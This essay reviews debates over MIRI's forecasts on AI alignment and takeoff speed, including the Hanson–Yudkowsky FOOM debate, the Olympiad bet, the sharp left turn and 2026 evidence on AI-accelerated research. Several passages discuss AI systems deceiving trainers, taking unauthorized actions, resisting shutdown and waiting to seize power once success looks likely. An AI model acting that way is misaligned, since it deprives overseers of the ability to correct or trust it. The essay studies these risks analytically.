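A commenter replying to Yudkowsky argued for updating because language models came to understand human values early. An AI can't care about human values until it understands them, and the old worry was that any AI capable enough to understand them would kill people before it could be made to care. Language models seem to understand a great deal about what people value while they are still too weak to be lethal, so developers can use that understanding as a target for training. The commenter still saw serious risk, because an AI might meet that target by caring about human values, by deceiving its trainers, or in some more detached way. But they wanted Yudkowsky to acknowledge the new situation instead of repeating that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values.

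MIRI's writers have acknowledged that they did not foresee some of how AI developed. In a passage Barnett quotes, Bensinger said he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 "before it can match humans in general science ability", and that this had updated some of their models of AI. After GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky told an interviewer that AI was spending longer in a strange, near-human range than he had really pictured. He said he had found it easier to imagine a machine with every capability than one with only some of them.

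Barnett suspected that this mistake explains why MIRI found specification so daunting. If machines learn to understand language only just before they become superintelligent, their understanding comes too late to help. He cited a 2010 exchange in which someone remarked that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that he would try to remember the line. This exchange is weaker evidence than it seems, because the discussion was not about alignment and "modestly harder" could still mean decades. The commenter was comparing language to chess, where a few decades separated the first program that could play legally from the one that beat the world champion.

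Bensinger agreed that AI's skill with language was surprising but thought it had little bearing on alignment. To conclude from it that alignment is easy, you would have to believe that poor language skills were a large part of the difficulty, and he said MIRI had never believed that.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a reason to think that it still matters when an AI acquires human-like concepts. He accepted that an AI can know what a concept means without being motivated by it, but he thought that having these concepts early makes it more likely that they will shape what the AI ends up wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, which "trained" humans to spread their genes but produced a species that uses contraception. Carlsmith pointed out that natural selection could never have aimed human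 motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. An AI, however, may have concepts like honesty and helpfulness while its developers are still shaping it.

The best objection to this came from a commenter on Barnett's essay, who said that the *relative* complexity of goals is what counts. A good model of the world makes human values easier to specify, but it does the same for every other goal. Suppose that for an AI with a crude picture of the world, "do what people value" takes 10,010 bits to express and "get high ratings in training" takes 10,000. For an AI with a rich picture, the same goals take 30 bits and 20. If training tends to find simpler goals, and each extra bit halves the odds, then training favors the ratings goal by 2^10, or about a thousand to one, in both cases, even though human values take far fewer bits to express in the second.

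Those numbers rest on the assumption that simplicity alone determines the outcome of training. In practice, developers also choose examples, inspect behavior and train against the failures they find, and they can do more of this with a system that understands the instructions. The early arrival of understanding therefore seems like good news for alignment, though how good is uncertain. The objection mainly shows why the drop in complexity shouldn't be used to estimate how much it helps.

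### Pressman, Habryka and one sentence of Bostrom's

In November 2025, the question of timing led to a dispute over how to read *Superintelligence*. John David Pressman (JDP) had argued in a LessWrong post, *varieties of doom*, that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs will probably understand what we mean by the goals we give them before they become superintelligent. As evidence that Bostrom was wrong, he cited the passage about the AI that puts electrodes in people's brains, where Bostrom wrote that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant".

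Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, couldn't see how this supported Pressman. It seemed to him that Pressman was accusing Bostrom of denying something and then quoting Bostrom saying it. Habryka stressed that he was objecting only to that paragraph. Pressman at first took the objection for bad faith, because the inference felt obvious to him.

Pressman spelled out the inference in about a dozen steps. The AI in Bostrom's example ends up with the wrong goal because programmers wrote the goal before the AI existed. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom pointed out that computer languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it all the way down to mathematical operations and memory addresses. Pressman reasoned that if a weaker, still controllable AI had contained a good representation of happiness, the programmers would have used that. Bostrom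 expected them to get the goal wrong, so he must have expected no such AI to be available in time. Pressman thought language models had shown otherwise. In his view, this had turned alignment from something nobody knew how to begin into something "merely tricky", though not automatic.

Habryka replied that he could now "at least see the shape of an argument", though he would need much longer to check it against the book. Pressman accepted that he had misjudged how obvious the point was, and drafted a clearer version. Another participant noticed a gap in Pressman's reasoning. Bostrom had called the problem one of *loading* values, so he might have expected weaker AIs to understand happiness while doubting that anyone could extract the concept and install it as a goal.

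Habryka was right about the sentence. Bostrom wrote that the AI may understand, so a reader who sees the sentence cited as proof of the opposite would reasonably be confused. Pressman has a plausible account of what the book assumes, but the sentence matters more than the assumption for judging whether someone moved a goalpost. If it takes a dozen steps to find a prediction in a book, the author didn't state it as a criterion and may never have noticed holding it. Pressman showed at most that Bostrom relied on an assumption that has since come to look doubtful, which is a fair criticism of the book.

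### Knowing what people mean, and doing it

On the evidence so far, MIRI's defenders could say that language models know what people want, but that whether they care about it remains open. A commenter called cubefox, replying to Yudkowsky, thought this understated the evidence. Developers train models further on examples of instructions and good responses, and the resulting models carry out requests as their users intended, at least when the task is to write something. A system that understood its users but didn't care what they wanted would have no obvious reason to behave this way. Barnett agreed. Cubefox did allow for exceptions, such as models that rhyme when asked for an unrhymed poem, perhaps knowing that the user didn't ask for rhymes.

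The researcher Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI on the history, went further than cubefox in the comments on Barnett's essay. He wrote that current models *do* care about people's preferences. In his view, the argument had always been about getting powerful AIs to care *robustly*, so that they still care when they run for a long time, pursue their aims much harder, and meet situations unlike their training. He said he would change his mind if there were a model that users could not talk out of its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs. Kovarik's position is more demanding than "the genie knows but doesn't care", and a critic might call it a new goalpost, but he was giving his own view and had not written any of the old essays.

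More recent writers point to evidence on both sides. *Alignment is proven tractable*, another LessWrong post, describes a child who asks a chatbot how to find the farm where the family dog went to live. The model worked out what had happened to the dog and told the child to ask their parents, whereas a literal-minded genie would have looked for farms. On the other side, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) lists toxic speech, invented facts, and AI agents that take unauthorized actions. It argues that because these models are probabilistic and general-purpose, no one can list every use and output in advance, so no one can finish aligning a model. Yudkowsky made a similar point about rules in 2007, when he kept finding new ways for the mother to die.

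The unauthorized actions are the most relevant of these failures because there are two ways to explain them. The agent may have misjudged what its user would allow, which would mean its grasp of human wishes is less reliable than Barnett supposed. Or it may have acted even though it can say, when shown the case, that the user would object. That would look more like the failure MIRI's writers say they had in mind all along. An investigator could often tell the difference by asking the model about the same action in a separate conversation. This test is imperfect because a model may reason worse in the middle of a long task than when it answers a single question, but it would be more informative about this dispute than a count of incidents.

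People who grew more worried each time a chatbot misbehaved should also count the far more frequent cases where chatbots did what their users meant. How much weight those cases deserve depends on whether current models resemble the dangerous ones. Barnett conceded that MIRI's writers may always have expected this kind of trouble only from systems far beyond GPT-4, in which case nothing seen so far would be evidence against their theory. He asked them to say at what level of capability the trouble would begin, and suggested some observations that might count against them.

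### Did MIRI's writers move this goalpost?

Barnett's charge implies that MIRI's writers moved the goalposts, though he did not use that word. In his account, they called specification hard, and now that it has become easier, they say the hard part was always something else.

All three called the problem hard in texts whose dates are known, and each can be held to what he wrote. But none of them named an observation that would show the difficulty had gone away. Soares, for example, said that the broom's objective left out most of what Mickey wanted, but he didn't say that a machine able to fill in the rest would make him more optimistic.

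Events have partly contradicted the claim. In 2017 nobody knew how to build a machine that could make sensible judgments about a huge range of ordinary outcomes, and now such machines exist. But no one has shown that their judgments stay sensible when a much stronger system is trying to score as highly as possible on them.

Barnett's case is strongest against the later accounts of what MIRI believed. In 2023 Soares recalled earlier writers arguing that an AI could obviously read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". In a 2017 talk, however, he had said the serious question was "how we can ensure that the objectives we've specified are correct". He did also mention the problem of making an AI care in that talk, and MIRI's technical agenda from the same period says that a system able to work out the intended goals might still not pursue them. MIRI's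 writers therefore didn't invent the point about caring after GPT-4, but they used to present it alongside specification, and they now put much less emphasis on specification. Bensinger's statement that MIRI never considered Barnett's function important is defensible if he meant a tool that matches ordinary human judgment, but hard to defend if he meant value specification, which has its own section in MIRI's research plan.

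There is an innocent explanation for some of the change. Yudkowsky and his colleagues used to picture an AI that would pursue whatever function its programmers installed. Modern training gives programmers no way to install one, so getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all became a bigger worry. MIRI's writers could have given this as a good reason to change emphasis.

The advocates admitted that language ability came sooner than they expected. They have not admitted that their emphasis changed, and mostly deny it. This is not goalpost moving as defined here, because they set no clear test and events have only partly contradicted them. But it does not meet the standard in *Logical Rudeness*, where Yudkowsky promised to make it visible when he withdrew a claim.

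## Predictions of a sudden jump in capability, and how they scored

MIRI's writers never said how capable an AI would have to be before it understood people. Yudkowsky was more definite about how fast AI would improve. In late 2008 he and Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They debated in person in June 2011, and in 2013 MIRI published the argument, with later additions, as a free ebook called *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Its more than 700 pages include many predictions by both men.

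### How an AI would go FOOM

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with an AI that can do AI research. It finds a better design for itself and adopts it. The new version is better at most intellectual work, including AI research, so it finds the next improvement sooner, and the version after that is faster still. Rival projects can't copy these gains, because their AIs have such different designs that an improvement to one is useless to the others. The first AI to start improving itself ends up far ahead of every person and every other machine.

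He called this FOOM. By his definition, the rise would happen "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and the resulting AI could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. The writer 1a3orn quotes this definition in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), which scores the debate.

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that small improvements add up to an explosion in a nuclear reactor, though they usually don't elsewhere. Each generation of neutrons sets off the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. After ten thousand generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if the factor is 0.999, and about 22 billion if it is 1.001. An engineer who slowly raises the factor sees very little happen until it passes 1. Self-improving AI might have a similar threshold, where each gain starts to produce more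 than one further gain of the same size. The comparison shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but not how long one round of AI improvement takes, which the prediction of "weeks or hours" depends on.

FOOM combines predictions about speed (weeks or hours), concentration (a single project leaves everyone else behind) and computing power (the project doesn't need much). Any of the three could be wrong even if the others were right. On computing power, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human.

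Hanson also expected enormous changes, though he thought the most likely route was through emulations, which are human brains scanned and run as software. In Haggstrom's (2013) summary, people could then copy minds cheaply, which would quickly transform the economy. But Hanson thought the growth would be spread across many firms that traded with and learned from one another. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, AIs, their owners and the economy around them would "undergo a collective FOOM". Hanson reasoned that most technologies improve through thousands of small contributions, which no single project could produce alone.

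### Christiano's measurable version

Much of the later argument has been about what "fast" means. Bostrom's definitions, which AI Impacts lists, are minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. They don't make clear what point to measure from.

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test based on economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual 3 or 4 percent. So even in Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy would grow far faster than it has in living memory.

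*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output triples every year and adds to what people produce, which is 1 unit a year. At first, AI produces only about 1 percent as much as people, so total output is about 1 unit. Four years later, AI produces as much as people, and the total is 2 units. A year after that, AI produces 3 units and people still produce 1, so the total is 4. With a little help from ordinary growth, output has doubled over four years before doubling in one, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI has gone from about 1 percent of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

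The researcher Tom Davidson built a more detailed model, which Scott Alexander discussed in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compared this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Someone can therefore reject FOOM and still expect very little time to react.

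### Scoring the Hanson debate

1a3orn limited himself to the debate ebook to avoid choosing only someone's best or worst forecasts. He looked for predictions that the next fifteen years had produced strong evidence for or against, and preferred ones that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once. For each, he asked whether a believer in Hanson's view or in Yudkowsky's would have been more surprised by what happened. The predictions concern how AI would develop on the way to FOOM, not FOOM itself.

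| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is entering knowledge by hand a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a little | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
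| Can the right design make up for a lack of human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes, about ten | No, it takes many small ones | Hanson, on one reading |

The question about entering knowledge by hand concerned Cyc, a project whose staff have typed in millions of facts as logical statements. Hanson admired it. Yudkowsky suggested replacing all the English words in such a system with random labels and seeing what it could still do. He thought Cyc might still be able to count but knew nothing about the real world. By 2011 Hanson had partly conceded, and nothing in today's language models comes from Cyc. Yudkowsky also did better than Hanson on emulation, though 1a3orn gave him only a little credit for that because both men had been very unsure about dates.

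Hanson's wins on sharing matter more, because FOOM depends on gains staying inside one project. Yudkowsky argued that even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concept of an apple, and their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for cars and computers, and sharing to get easier. Researchers did converge on neural networks, and then largely on one type, the transformer. They routinely reuse parts of one model in another. They can also average the parameters of two image generators adapted from the same original and get a sensible blend. But Hanson's two wins here come from nearly the same disagreement, so counting the rows of the table exaggerates his lead.

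On computing power, Yudkowsky expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. 1a3orn thought this described 2012 well, when the makers of an image recognizer called AlexNet used graphics chips to train a much bigger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months.

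Predictions about how much AI would rely on human knowledge are harder to score. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games, and beat every program that had studied them. Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for narrow tools like that. Later language models can do far more than play Go, and developers train them on a large fraction of everything people have written.

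1a3orn also checked a prediction that Yudkowsky remembered making. More than a decade after the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that he had told Hanson humans can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", and that GPT-3 had since proved him right about how widely simple systems generalize. 1a3orn searched the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. He found a similar claim, that an AI able to replace a human biologist could learn many other jobs, but it doesn't say that a simple design would be enough. Yudkowsky may have made the car argument somewhere else. Still, claiming credit for a forecast that isn't in the text, like moving a goalpost, makes a record look better than the documents support.

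Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, but that a reasonable person could say anything from "about the same" to "much better". One reviewer thought 1a3orn had misread some of the evidence. Another suggested that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. A separate essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, called Yudkowsky's record on technological risks "at best fairly mixed".

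### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay on takeoff section by section, and then the two argued in a chat room. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky explains what he expected to see before the end.

Yudkowsky expected to see very little beforehand, at least in economic statistics. Christiano had described a fast takeoff as annual growth leaping from 3 percent to 3,000 percent. Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay at 5 percent until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought regulation would keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much, because an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour makes little difference if people can already design one in a day and then spend years getting permission to sell it. So he was willing to argue that Christiano's four-year doubling would not come first.

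This reflected a disagreement about how much near misses could do. Christiano expected any world-changing AI to have slightly worse predecessors that were already changing the world quite a lot. He said that several years before an AI could FOOM in a day, another would have been able to do it in a month, so the slower one would have FOOMed first. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our brain technology but have not got 10 percent of the way to the Moon. Christiano's essay had anticipated this objection, arguing that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replied that inventors often succeed with an odd prototype in an area where few others are investing, as the Wright brothers did.

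Much of the argument was about whether DeepMind's Go programs had been a sudden jump of this kind. In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated how large the jump was. Go programs had been improving at a steady rate since 1980, and he first put DeepMind's best system about five years ahead of its competition. After redoing the calculation, he raised this to ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He still thought the jump had happened because so few people had spent money on Go, and he expected fewer such jumps as AI became a big industry.

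Yudkowsky repeatedly said that events had caught people like Christiano off guard. Annoyed, Christiano asked what Yudkowsky predicted for the next few years that Christiano didn't. They took OpenAI's coding model, Codex, as a test case. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. That was an honest statement of uncertainty, but because it allowed for both outcomes, he can't count either as a successful prediction.

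Coding assistants did improve step by step, and investment in AI rose enormously, as Christiano had predicted. He wrongly predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter who had reread part of the transcript thought Christiano looked "mildly better", but complained that it was hard to say because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

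### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear disagreement in November 2021, over whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for high school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16. Christiano also put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad in that period below 4 percent.

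Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, including how much credibility each of them could gain. Yudkowsky had put the probability of a gold medal at 16 percent, and Christiano had put it at 8 percent. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit (the base-2 logarithm of 16/8). If it didn't, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit (the base-2 logarithm of 92/84, or about 0.13), because Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal was unlikely.

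In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. OpenAI said that its model had worked under the same rules as the human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Both companies' models solved the same five of the six problems but failed on the hardest, so the outcome Christiano had given a 4 percent chance did not happen. Yudkowsky won the bet on gold, and Christiano confirmed it.

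Christiano had said beforehand that this result would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he had also given reasons not to read much into it. Few people had been investing in automated proof, so he had no trend to extrapolate, and he called his forecast a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. One commenter had pointed out in advance that most deep-learning researchers would probably give a probability above 16 percent, and those researchers don't generally believe in FOOM. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The bet is good evidence that Christiano underestimated AI progress in mathematics, but weak evidence that AI capability will jump within weeks or hours.

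Yudkowsky had also wanted to bet on events he thought more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was, such as the world economy doubling in four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on growth, but they had trouble agreeing on how Yudkowsky could collect, because in Yudkowsky's view the world would already be ending by the time he could win.

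### What MIRI's people had expected

In August 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and used to work at MIRI, started a discussion about a concession Yudkowsky had just made on X. A chart from 2008 had put a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence. The idea was that their brains have nearly the same design, and that a chimpanzee is much further away from either. After someone wrote that the chart now looked completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the two, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defense, he said that the distance was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with models released in 2024. He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered him on the subject.

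Shlegeris was pleased, because he had long considered the chart MIRI's most obvious mistake and felt that its writers had never publicly acknowledged it. Adam Scholl then objected that the chart's real point was how much room there is above Einstein, which recent AI doesn't contradict. Shlegeris apologized for being sloppy. But Yudkowsky said that Shlegeris didn't need to take anything back, because he himself had indeed been admitting that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from the idiot to Einstein.

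Shlegeris also described a stronger claim. He said that when he worked at MIRI, he understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from being "almost totally incapable of intellectual work" to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. He thought many of the other predictions MIRI's circle made at the time only made sense if you believed this. He wished everyone, himself included, had been clearer about what they were predicting.

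Several people replied that the debates had always been about later systems. Scholl recalled that they were mostly about how quickly AI would improve once it was far more advanced than today's systems. World output had not doubled in four years, or even visibly changed course, so by Christiano's test takeoff hadn't begun. Another person added that if very powerful AI arrives soon, while the economy still looks ordinary, that would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

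Another reply was that the training method explains the lack of a sudden jump. On this view, language models reach roughly human ability very quickly by imitating people, but researchers then have to push them further by hand. A different kind of AI could still pass quickly through the human range. A skeptical commenter answered that the usual measures, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, had kept rising smoothly, without the slowdown this theory implies.

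The defense about later systems predates 2025. In the 2021 transcript, before ChatGPT existed, Christiano asked whether it would be surprising if, after ten years, AI had become a pretty big deal but no one had built a fully general one. Yudkowsky said, "Mildly but not too surprising". The original definition of FOOM is less helpful, because it gives the length of the jump but not how capable the AI would be when the jump began. Shlegeris recalls the jump starting from an AI that can hardly do anything. Alexander similarly once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and is building a ring around the sun by February 1.

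Yudkowsky's published words fit either of two versions of the prediction. In one, the jump starts from an AI with about the intelligence of a cow. Events have refuted that version, since AI has spent years doing useful intellectual work without overpowering anyone. They have not refuted the other, in which the jump starts from an AI that can do AI research on its own.

### Speed, concentration and computing power

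**Speed.** The prediction that a self-improving AI would make the jump in weeks or hours is still open. The broader expectation that AI would pass quickly through the range of human ability has failed. Yudkowsky conceded this publicly, as he once demanded that others do when they were wrong. He did so late, and only after someone else brought up the chart, but he did not move the goalposts. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* described AI as having "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month". An update to the same article explains why many experts suddenly began predicting, in early 2026, that an intelligence explosion was imminent. Gradual progress so far doesn't rule that out, because progress could still speed up suddenly once AI can improve itself.

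**Concentration.** Yudkowsky pictured a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement", and he was serious enough about it that in 2006 MIRI, under its earlier name, was asking for money to build a self-improving AI itself. Leading AI now comes from very large companies with similar capabilities, as Google and OpenAI showed at the Olympiad. Hanson was much closer to the truth about this. Nobody has tested whether one company would pull ahead of the others once its AI did most of the research. Yudkowsky also wrote in the debate book that he couldn't rule out a large agency with huge amounts of hardware getting there first, so the rise of big AI companies counts against his main forecast but doesn't contradict everything he said.

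Yudkowsky's prediction about computing power has done worst. Today's AI was built with vastly more hardware than any desktop from 2008, which would have badly surprised anyone who relied on his view. In 2021 he granted that recent results had come from "people spending huge compute", but he attributed this to the researchers' limits, not to a basic fact about computer science. He may still be right that a desktop could run a human-level mind, but the forecast was wrong because the researchers' limits were part of what he was forecasting. The same explanation could also be given for any amount of spending. He has since called for international limits on large clusters of AI chips, a policy that makes more sense if hardware matters a great deal. He made only a partial admission as his emphasis changed, less than he made about speed.

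Algorithms could still matter more than computing power at the end. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* estimated that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. If so, the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, without more computing power. Developers would still have needed enormous amounts of hardware to build those first systems.

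## Whether the risk argument depends on a sudden jump

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, a month after Yudkowsky's concession about the village idiot and Einstein. To critics, he seems to have lost a premise of his argument without changing its conclusion.

People can honestly stop expecting a sudden jump in AI capability and still expect catastrophe if they have other reasons to, but they should usually become less sure of it. Suppose someone gave a jump an 80 percent chance, and thought catastrophe was 95 percent likely after a jump and 60 percent likely without one. Their overall estimate of catastrophe would be 88 percent. If they later cut the chance of a jump to 30 percent, that estimate should fall to about 70 percent. It would stay the same only if catastrophe were just as likely under gradual progress, so anyone who gives up the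 jump and keeps the same odds needs to argue that it is.

### What the jump was for

According to a critical essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, variants of the FOOM story still drive arguments about AI risk.

In the original argument, a sudden jump in AI capability removed two safeguards. Engineers normally make a product safe by releasing it, seeing what breaks and fixing it, but they can't do that if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable within days. The jump also left no rival AI strong enough to stop the leading one. Without the jump, a risk advocate has to explain why people don't correct the AI in time and why rival AIs don't stop it.

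In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano expected people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems that learn to hit measurable targets. For example, reported crimes are easier to measure than actual ones, and a system told to reduce reported crimes may do it by discouraging people from reporting them. Each system would seem to work, and anyone who refused to use them would fall behind, so society would slowly lose the ability to notice what was going wrong or to change course. Some systems might also learn to seek influence because it helps them score well. They would behave well while that served their goals, until a shock such as a war made many of them fail together. The scenario includes many rival AIs, but they share the same faults.

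Christiano had argued against a sudden jump the year before, so he had no such premise to drop. He also gives catastrophe much lower odds than MIRI does, as you would expect, since people have more chances to recover in his scenario.

### The sharp left turn

MIRI's account changed in a different way. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted a *sharp left turn*, when some AI's skills would start to work far outside anything it had trained on, but its good behavior would not carry over in the same way. The AI would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, probably without explicit training for the tasks it did most skillfully.

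His reason was that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training on any of them pushes an AI toward competence. Nothing pushes its goals toward its makers' goals as strongly, because a good reasoner can pursue almost any goal. A more competent AI will also see that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goals.

In his example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains AI systems in video games. The systems follow objectives given in English, let designated characters remove them from the game, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the turn. The training that corrected its reasoning errors still works, but the training that made it accept shutdown no longer does.

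Soares said the sharp left turn didn't require an AI to improve itself, since humans left the other animals behind without rewriting their own brains. But he still expected a sudden jump. When people objected that some larger organization would already have a slightly worse AI, he replied that humans had put a sharp kink in the historical curves for animal airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. The sharp left turn therefore gives the jump a new cause, and critics are wrong to treat it as an argument for danger without a jump. He thought people would probably kill themselves by accident "within a few years" of having general AI, which is a much looser timescale than "weeks or hours".

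He also said he might change his mind if he saw AI pass certain thresholds without a turn, though he could only hope to recognize those thresholds when he saw them. AI has gained many abilities since 2022, but readers can't tell from his essay whether any of them marks one of those thresholds.

Other people think alignment generalizes *farther* than capabilities. The researcher Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and ended up mostly pessimistic. He argued that people disagree partly because some picture an AI working largely on its own, while others picture one that humans keep checking.

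### One try

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares made an argument meant to hold however fast AI progresses. They divided AI development into a "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and an "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They argued that engineers can test their ideas only in the "before", but the ideas have to work on the first try in the "after". In an appendix they considered slow progress and compared it to raising unfriendly dragons as slaves. However slowly the dragons grew, they would act together to kill their owners once they matured.

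Barnett and colleagues, who quote both passages, see no reason to expect such a sharp division. Cars and planes became safer because people used them, found faults and fixed them. They argue that AI will pass through many levels of power between helpless and unstoppable. Microsoft is already at an intermediate level, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. Barnett and colleagues also imagine people genetically engineering their descendants to be smarter over many generations. The final generation could easily defeat everyone unenhanced, but there would have been many chances to notice problems on the way. They reply to the dragon analogy that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up slowly would make them easier to tame. But language models, which do exist, became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched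 what went wrong and patched it.

That last point is their best, because the dragon analogy starts with unfriendly dragons and assumes that the owners learn nothing useful while the dragons grow, which is what's in dispute. But Microsoft and the enhanced humans are weak examples too. Microsoft consists of people who can refuse orders, and enhanced humans would presumably inherit ordinary human motives. Both examples show that power can increase gradually, but the book's argument is that an AI's behavior may change once it has enough power, even if it gained that power gradually.

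### What each side needs to be true

For Barnett and colleagues to be right, dangerous faults must show up while people can still recover from them, and the repairs must keep working in stronger systems. For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, the worst faults must stay hidden until the AI could win, or the repairs must fail at about that point. Other AIs and institutions must also be unable to contain that AI.

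Suppose every copy of some AI would try to seize power once it thought its chance of success was above 90 percent. Developers who test it when its real chance is 5 percent, then 20, then 50, will see nothing wrong, even if those tests are years apart. The book's argument depends on this case. But AIs can misjudge their chances. If 10,000 copies are running and one in a thousand is badly overconfident, about ten will try too early and get caught, which gives the developers the kind of warning that Barnett and colleagues expect. The developers' fix might then teach the AI not to want power, or it might teach the AI to judge its chances better and wait.

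Speed still matters because it limits the number of fixes. If finding and repairing a fault takes four months, and four years pass between the first visible failures and an AI that could win, developers get twelve rounds. If only four months pass, they get one. Barnett and colleagues wrote that iteration should work unless AI moves "instantaneously" from weak to unstoppable. That is too generous to their side, because a few months might also be too short. Yudkowsky and Soares's view that speed is irrelevant holds only if twelve rounds are about as useless as one.

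### A faster pace in 2026

The most direct evidence about speed comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

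The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

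The cause is harder to check than the pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

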